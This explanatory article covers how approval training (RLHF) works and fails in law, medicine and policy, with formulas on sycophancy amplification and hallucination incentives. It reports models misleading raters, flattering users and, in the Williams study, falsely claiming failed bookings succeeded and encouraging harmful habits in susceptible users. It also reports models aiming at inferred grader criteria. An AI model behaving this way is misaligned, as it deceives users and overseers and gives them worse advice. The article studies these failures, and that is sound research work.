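# AI trained on human approval in law, medicine, policy and strategic advice

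## Training on human approval and the kinds of work that cannot be checked automatically

Approval training means training an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn language models, programs that generate text, into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The method works well when a rater can see which of two answers is better, but in law, medicine, public policy and business strategy the rater often cannot. A wrong answer that is well organized and cites a statute or a drug trial looks much like a right one, and the client or patient who later reads it is usually no better able to judge it than the rater was.

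### How approval training works

Training on human approval predates the current chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour came closer to the goal. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to general-purpose language models, using about forty hired raters. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. Developers have since replaced many parts of the method, but the steps used in the 2022 work are still the place to start in understanding it.

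Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word fragment, or token, in a very large body of text. The larger of the two Chinese models described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained continues text plausibly and does little else. Given a legal question, it may produce an answer or more legal questions, since web pages contain both.

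Next, people write good responses to sample prompts (other models now write many of them), and developers train the model to imitate those responses. The model then behaves like an assistant, but its answers vary a good deal in quality, and writing enough examples to fix that would cost too much.

So the developer collects comparisons. A rater sees one prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Choosing is faster than writing, and people find it easier to rank two answers than to score each out of ten. Some of this data comes from paid raters and some from volunteers. On the public site Chatbot Arena, for instance, users type in their own questions, compare two models' answers side by side and vote.

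Asking a person about every answer the model tries out during training would be far too slow, and that is why the fourth step exists. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a single number r, and the usual assumption ties those numbers to choices as follows:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores and has no term for whether either answer is true. If one answer scores 3 and another scores 2, the formula predicts that a rater will choose the first about 73% of the time.

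In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts x and answers y, is then

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on ordinary answers. Its scores for strange text are close to guesses, and without the penalty an optimiser will tend to find some strange text with a very high score. The penalty offers less protection against raters' mistakes about ordinary-looking answers,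 because the model can move towards those answers without drifting far, and optimisation can magnify even a slight bias in the raters' choices.

### True quality, human judgment and the learned reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people conflate when they talk about training a model to give "good" answers. True quality is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive at scale. Human judgment is what developers collect instead, typically from individual raters who each have a few minutes. These raters take shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and earlier studies found that raters approved flawed answers that were assertive or long, or that agreed with them. The learned reward is the reward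 model's imitation of that judgment. Developers can compute it for every answer in training, but it inherits the raters' weaknesses.

The three can differ even for an ordinary legal question. In an invented example, a business owner writes that a supplier delivered faulty machines five years ago, under a written contract governed by New York law, and asks whether it is too late to sue.

One answer is that there is still time to sue, because New York allows six years for contract claims. It includes a citation to section 213 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules. A second answer is that it is probably too late, because sales of goods come under a different statute, section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which allows four years from delivery. That statute makes an exception where a warranty explicitly covers future performance, so the second answer ends with a question about what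 the warranty says.

An experienced commercial lawyer would quickly see that the second answer is better. A rater with three minutes might look up section 213, find the six years there, and choose the first answer. The section makes an exception for sales of goods, but in a subordinate clause that is easy to miss. The first answer is also shorter and firmer, and it is what the owner hoped to hear. Human judgment can therefore differ from true quality even when the rater checks a source.

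The learned reward can also go wrong even when a careful rater picks the second answer. The reward model fits thousands of choices at once, and if raters tended to prefer a definite "yes" with a section number to "probably not, and please send the warranty", it may still score the first answer higher. It is trained to predict raters' choices, which does not necessarily require it to represent the New York law of limitation periods.

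Wen and colleagues compared human judgment, a training reward and actual correctness in programming, where correctness is easy to compute. They gave computer science and engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and determined the true answer with a full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem. In a pilot study, students had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them with a reward for programs that passed the two simplest tests. That reward correlated with the students' judgments at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one student's judgments and another's. Actual correctness correlated with the students' judgments at only 0.49, so a reward can be a poor guide to correctness precisely because it closely imitates human approval.

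The two gaps differ in how much harm they do. When a model exploits an error that only the reward model makes, the result is often plainly bad, and people reject it. For example, an older summarisation system trained on a crude word-overlap score produced barely readable summaries. When a model exploits the raters' own weaknesses, the raters approve the answer, and the customer is likely to accept it too.

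### When the truth arrives

Whether a developer can avoid relying on approval depends largely on how soon and how easily someone can find out whether an answer was right. A program can check some answers immediately, and a person or a search tool can check others in a minute. For other questions, the right answer becomes clear only months or years later, and for some it never becomes clear. Law, medicine and software all contain these four kinds of question, though fields differ in how much of each they contain.

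| When the truth arrives | Software and mathematics | Law | Medicine | Policy and strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, from a program | Does the code pass its tests? Is the formal proof valid? | On what date does a four-year period end? | What dose does this body weight give? | Do the budget lines add up? |
| By cheap lookup | Does this library function exist? | Does this case exist? | Does this trial exist? | Does the cited report contain this figure? |
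| Late | Does the system survive real traffic? | How does the court rule? | Does the patient recover? | Does the forecast come true? |
| Never cleanly | Was this the best design? | Was it wise to sue? | Was more treatment right for this patient? | Was this the best advice? |

The question about the faulty machines involves every row of the law column. A program can count the years since delivery, and a lookup confirms that both statutes exist. A judge might decide in two years whether this warranty "explicitly" covers future performance, if the parties do not settle first. The question of whether the owner should sue a supplier the business still depends on has no answer that anyone could enter in a training set.

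Even the work in the top row requires some human judgment. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking an answer against a known solution makes the outcome easy to verify, but the developer must still decide what to reward and by how much, and may also care about style, consistency or length. A quick lookup can show that a case exists, which catches fabrication (stating a source, quotation or fact that does not exist), but somebody has to read the case to learn whether it supports the point.

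Outcomes that become known only later are hard to use in training. They arrive after the training run has ended, and they are a noisy measure of the advice, since patients can recover after bad advice and sound arguments can lose in court. They also show only the results of the option that was chosen. A hospital learns what happened to a patient it operated on, but not what would have happened without the operation. For policy advice, this leaves almost no usable evidence, because a country adopts one policy at a time and its citizens disagree about what would count as success.

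A judgment domain is a field where no program can settle most questions of quality, and where the truth becomes known late or never. Many parts of the work in such a field can still be checked automatically. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast mathematics and coding, where a final answer or a test suite can verify correctness, with open-ended questions in medicine and science, where an answer has to be correct, complete, relevant, safe and well reasoned all at once. A program may be able to confirm parts of such an answer, but it cannot weigh a missing warning against an irrelevant paragraph.

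### What developers disclose about models in 2026

Current models learn from more than human approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an output is correct. For open-ended questions, many developers now use rubric rewards, in which a grader model checks the output against a list of criteria written for the question. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between reward models built on preferences, which apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Rubrics are an attempt to get some of the advantages of both, but they depend heavily on the quality of the grader.

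Developers of open models publish the fullest descriptions of their training methods. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), programs check logic, coding and whether the model followed instructions. Another model judges whether science and mathematics answers are right, which gave results about 2% better on average than a plain mathematics checker in the developer's own tests. For tasks that nobody can verify, a reward model trained on pairs of preferences compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. A learned preference can reward length, and the developers added a length penalty to stop answers from growing during training. A grader scores research reports against a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. A legal memorandum would presumably be graded by one of these last two methods.

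DeepSeek has moved further from the classical pipeline. *DeepSeek-V4* still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it drops the conventional single-number reward model, and the model in training grades its own answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together, with what the report calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". More than ten specialist models trained in this general way then serve as teachers for the model that DeepSeek releases. This saves a great deal of human labour, and DeepSeek reports that the scoring is robust. Self-grading is a concern in judgment domains, though, because a model that has not learned about the carve-out for sales of goods will probably not notice when its own answer omits it.

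The largest American companies disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes post-training in general terms, as work to align the model's behaviour with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. It adds that crowd workers help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The scale of the rest of the training can be seen indirectly from an automated review that Anthropic used to look for unwanted behaviour. The review covered roughly one and a half million reinforcement-learning episodes from the final phase of training, spread over thousands of training environments. Among other problems, Anthropic found that the model tended to aim at the grading criteria it had inferred instead of the task it had been given.

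Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same habit in more detail. The grader in a training environment may be another language model or a fixed rule. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model's output mentioned a grader in most long episodes of agentic coding, in which the model works through many steps by itself. In environments that train for alignment and for being helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic does not think most of these cases involve gaming the grader. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the newer Fable 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in how it describes training.

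OpenAI has disclosed more about its training data than about its rewards. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a format for the EU's AI Act, the company trained the model on web text, licensed and synthetic material, and some conversations from products such as ChatGPT. It also worked with experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work". This does not show whether experts or anyone else scored the model's own attempts. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but does not describe the grading.

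Neither company's account gives proportions, so outsiders cannot say what share of a leading model's training rests on approval. "Trained mostly on human approval" is probably no longer the right description of the whole process, given how much of the published recipes consists of code, mathematics and other tasks with automatic checks. It fits the judgment part of training better, although the judge is increasingly a model. No test suite exists for whether the owner of the faulty machines should sue, so the score has to come from a person's preference, a model's imitation of that preference, or a grader's reading of a checklist.

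## How raters' preferences become model behaviour

Approval training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If raters pick one kind of answer a little more often than they should, the reward model gives that kind a slightly higher score, and reinforcement learning may then make it the model's usual answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when this happens. Its main case is sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unsound, but the mathematics applies to any feature of an answer that raters overvalue.

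### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The formula in the previous section that ties a reward model's scores to raters' choices is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Turned round, it converts choices into a difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = log( P / (1 − P) )

Here P is the share of raters who choose A. Suppose raters compare two answers to a legal question, one confident but unsupported and the other cautious and sound, and choose the confident one 62% of the time. The reward gap is then log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. A developer reviewing these labels would probably not be alarmed, since 38% of raters chose the better answer and people often disagree about hard questions.

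### From a reward gap to a habit

Shapira and colleagues write the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. (This β is the inverse of the one in the previous section, which stood for the penalty itself.) The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times the exponential of β times its reward, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. If the confident answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the other answer's, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^(0.5β), which is about 2.7 when β is 2 and 7.4 when β is 4.

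If the starting model gives the confident answer 20% of the time, training raises that share to about 40% at a β of 2 and to 65% at a β of 4, which is more than the 62% of raters who liked the answer. If the starting share is 2%, a β of 2 raises it to only about 5%.

| Share of confident answers before training | After, β = 2 | After, β = 4 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |
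| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that training reaches the ideal policy, and that all confident answers earn the same reward and all cautious answers earn the same, lower one. The general result of Shapira and colleagues does without the assumption of equal rewards. Let g be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a cautious one. Training changes its average by

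E*[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀( g, e^(β·r) ) / Z(x)

E* is the average under the trained model, and E₀ and Cov₀ are the average and the covariance under the starting model. The covariance is positive when the behaviour and high rewards tend to occur together among the starting model's own answers, and in that case training makes the behaviour more common. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change becomes

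p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the behaviour's starting share, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(β·r) among answers with and without it. In the example with β at 2, the cautious answer's reward can be set to zero, which makes m₁ about 2.72, m₀ equal to 1 and Z about 1.34. Since p(1 − p) is 0.16, the change is about 0.20, and the share rises from 20% to 40%.

The factor p(1 − p) explains why a habit that starts at 2% grows slowly under moderate optimisation. If the starting model almost always corrects a false belief, there is very little agreement for the reward to amplify. Pretraining and imitation matter a good deal because they determine how common the habit is at the start.

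Unequal rewards within a class of answers can change how much training shifts agreement, and even the direction of the shift. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), so light optimisation (small β) makes it more common. Once β passes about 0.3, the rare excellent correction raises the average of e^(β·r) for corrections above that for agreement, and training makes agreement less common than it was at the start. The reverse can happen if a few sycophantic answers score extremely well.

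For the same reason, the share of comparisons that agreement wins doesn't reliably predict whether training will favour it. Under light optimisation, that depends on the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because raters' strong dislike of the tenth answer outweighs their mild preference for the other nine.

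### Evidence that raters favour agreement

Whether raters create a reward gap has to be tested with data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. They used a language model to label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and then used a regression to predict the raters' choices from the labels. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also rewarded truthfulness.

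Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access and did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, also tended to prefer corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This is worrying for law and medicine, where raters without expertise routinely face hard misconceptions.

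Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model. Using the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers reduced other forms. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences cannot be the only cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that raters simply like agreement. The study graded comparisons from three datasets and recorded whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result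 in all three datasets, and the margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

Even these margins could matter, because training can amplify them. Leaving ties aside, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, close to the 62% in the worked example. If a reward model learned this as a flat bonus for agreement, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree about 51% of the time at a β of 4. With the Community Alignment figures, it would reach only 27%. A reward model that could tell valid claims from invalid ones would do less harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, so we can't tell from their data whether a reward model would learn the flat bonus or the distinction. They warn, however, that a reward model might still learn a broad link between agreement and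 reward from a dataset full of valid claims.

Replacing raters with a grader model does not necessarily remove the pressure towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on rubrics that emphasised each of 20 values and, separately, on rubrics that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites. This difference is modest, though it had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had also picked values likely to produce it; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

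The behaviour also depends partly on the text in the model's context. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so current training methods can evidently produce models that differ widely in how much a profile affects them.

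### From reward scores to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps predict what optimisation does. They used factual questions where the user either adds a wrong guess or challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, the question is how to protect yourself against defamation claims in the United States. The model correctly chooses "never making false statements", and the user objects.

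For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the corrective answers did on the rest. The theory therefore predicts that optimisation will increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others.

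To check this, the researchers split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement. They then had a different model answer them using best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. As predicted, when N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. The answering model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

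Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring of N answers, so even a tiny difference in score can decide which one is returned. If confident answers always scored slightly above cautious ones, a model that produces confident answers 20% of the time would return one 59% of the time under best-of-four. In practice the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, which weakens the effect.

The 30 to 40% figure should be treated with some caution. The three reward models had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The instruction to support the user may also have produced warmer or more assertive prose, in which case part of the gap reflects a preference for that style. Style is less of a problem in the best-of-N test, because the answering model received no instruction to agree or to correct.

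### A penalty for agreement

If the reward gap causes the drift, subtracting the gap should stop it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user's belief is false, the developer replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), where λ = max( 0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀) )

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. If the confident answer in the worked example is also the one that agrees with the user, λ equals the reward gap of 0.5, and training leaves the share of such answers at 20%. This penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among all those no more sycophantic than the starting model, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. It does not remove sycophancy the starting model already had. The researchers did not train a model with it, but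 they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

A is hard to measure in practice. People often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse the belief without mentioning it. If a business owner asks which court to sue a supplier in, a helpful list of courts implies that there is still a claim to bring. Shapira and colleagues note that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched human labels on about 92% of test items, which is encouraging, but they used it only to evaluate models, not to train them.

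The penalty also requires the developer to know that the user's belief is false. This is easy when the question is about a country's capital, but for the owner of the faulty machines in the previous section, the developer would have to work out which limitation period applies. A developer who could reliably do this for every training question would have little need for raters' approval.

### Biases that a whole workforce shares

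Developers commonly check raters against one another, and may retrain or drop a rater who often disagrees with the others. This helps detect carelessness, because careless raters make different mistakes, but it misses mistakes that most raters make. If most raters find the six-year limit for contract claims and stop there, a rater who goes on to find the four-year rule for sales of goods will disagree with them and look unreliable.

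Taking a majority vote can make matters worse. If each of five raters independently has a 62% chance of choosing the confident unsupported answer, the majority will choose it about 72% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a reward gap of about 0.9 between the two answers, nearly twice the gap it would learn from individual raters' labels. Adding raters improves the labels on easy questions, where each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, but makes them worse on questions where the typical rater errs.

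Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress shifts their choices by δ, the average label shifts by f × δ, however many labels the developer buys. For example, if 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points, an even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap becomes about 0.12.

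Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much independent information as 48 people. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters, and the evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Even without stress, a shared time limit or lack of legal training would reduce the independent information raters provide.

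### Paid annotators and live users

Approval can come from paid annotators or from users of the finished product, and the two sources have different weaknesses. Paid annotators usually have no personal stake in the answer, while users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are often rating advice about their own lives. Collecting ratings from users costs the developer nothing.

Users tend to rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. It also reports three experiments in which 2,405 participants read or received advice about conflicts with other people. In one of them, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done.

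Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, reported 6 to 9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. But the sycophantic advice also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments had no neutral condition, and advice about quarrels differs from advice about contracts or drugs. Still, they show that people can rate worse advice more highly, even when they know the situation better than anyone.

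Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a misconception tends to favour the answer that shares it. Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly support this. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on their own prompts, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Across all claims, though, Anthropic's paid workers favoured agreement slightly more than the Arena's users did, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

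The best-known failure of training on users' ratings was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. The update reached all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users by 25 April, and OpenAI began to restore the earlier version three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

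The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in how the signals are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores correcting the user 0.3 higher than agreeing, while users' ratings score agreeing 0.5 higher. If users' ratings carry 20% of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, correcting scores 0.14 higher overall. If the ratings carry 40%, agreeing scores 0.02 higher, and training begins to push the model towards agreement.

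The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the positive response from users. OpenAI wrote in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update combined several changes, so the episode does not show how much of the problem the ratings alone caused.

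Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such ratings in isolation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, a booking tool failed without the user being able to see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, since admitting the error tended to get a bad rating. In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and only 2% of them would rate encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage the habits in those users and gave appropriate advice to the rest.

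The optimal-policy formula explains this result because it applies to each prompt separately. When a message reveals something about the user, the reward can favour bad advice for one person and good advice for the next, and average scores will barely show the difference. Williams and colleagues found that standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the original model from the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible.

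A model usually has no information about which paid annotator will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators who hold the conversation themselves are an exception, because they reveal something about who they are.

Countermeasures had limited success. Mixing in conventional safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking. The simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit, but Wen and colleagues observed a related effect with human evaluators. The bad advice in the therapy task also appeared even when only one user in fifty rewarded it.

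## Why a fabricated answer sounds as certain as a correct one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. The researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

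The model did not know the birthday but answered anyway, and none of its three answers expressed any doubt. The fabrication and the missing doubt have different causes, though people often treat them as a single failure. Fabrication begins in pretraining and would happen without any human raters. Raters contribute much more to the missing doubt.

### Facts with no pattern

Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur across billions of sentences. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has seen many people's birthdays is no better at predicting a particular person's.

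Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Any language model can double as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and an error otherwise. A model that rarely produced errors would make a good classifier. So where no classifier can do well, because true and false statements look alike, the model must produce errors. In symbols,

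err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_c is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, where calibration is the match between how sure a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could reduce its prediction loss just by rescaling them.

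For arbitrary facts, the bound reduces to a rule of thumb. After pretraining, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The rule rests on Alan Turing's estimator for unseen events. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it.

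The theorem covers only models that are well calibrated to language, so it does not show that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know", though it would be badly calibrated as a model of language. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory has no separate notion of truth, because it defines a fact as whatever the documents contain. By that standard, a model that repeats a superseded rule from an old textbook has not hallucinated. Real training text contains many such rules, so real error rates are probably higher than the bound.

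Writing out its reasoning can help a model when the answer follows from something it already has, but can't supply a missing fact, such as a person's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because models process chunks of text instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

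### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers teach models to say "I don't know" to some extent, but the usual way of grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score, 0.05 points, than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing fabrications.

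Their proposal is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a t of 0.5 an error costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, an arithmetic slip), and at 0.9 it costs 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 points under ordinary grading. At a t of 0.9 it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or minus 1, and the model does better to abstain. At 95% confidence the expected score is +0.5 and it should answer.

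Stating the threshold matters because no single level of caution suits every use. Someone collecting ideas for a talk may want every guess, while someone checking a drug dose may want none. If the question gives the threshold, one model can in principle serve both. Otherwise the developer has to pick a compromise, and the model will lose marks on a benchmark with a different hidden penalty.

This argument is about incentives, and the paper doesn't include a training experiment to show how large the effect is. But the logic extends beyond benchmarks. A training reward of 1 for passing an automatic check and 0 for everything else also favours guessing over admitting ignorance, so replacing human raters with a checker would not by itself stop fabrication. Search helps by supplying missing facts, but when it finds nothing, this grading still favours a guess.

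### Why doubt inside the model need not reach the text

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. In the birthday test, the probability was evidently spread over many dates, since three attempts produced three different ones. But the user sees only the chosen token, so "15" reads the same whether its probability was 99% or 4%.

A model expresses doubt in words by producing extra tokens, such as "I'm not sure, but". The likelihood of those tokens depends on how often people write them in similar contexts and on what later training rewarded. Pretraining doesn't tie them to how widely the model's probability is spread over possible dates. Encyclopaedias and obituaries state birthdays without hedging, and people seldom publish that they don't know one. Even a perfectly calibrated pretrained model would therefore state wrong dates without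 hedging. Its calibration would mean that it gives a date to which it assigns 4% probability about 4% of the time, which someone who asks only once can't observe.

Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activations, or its replies when asked about its own answer, helped predict whether the answer was right. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers also exposes some fabrications, but it will tend to miss a misconception that the model repeats every time.

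Post-training can also make a model's internal probabilities less accurate. In 2023 OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and colleagues reprint them. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched the option's chance of being right, but the match was worse afterwards. The plots cover only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so they don't show how sure GPT-4 sounded in prose. They also don't separate the effect of human ratings from the effect of the rest of the training.

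### What raters do to hedges

Experiments from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old, directly tested how people and reward models respond to confident wording. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers checked 300 examples more carefully for each type of error.

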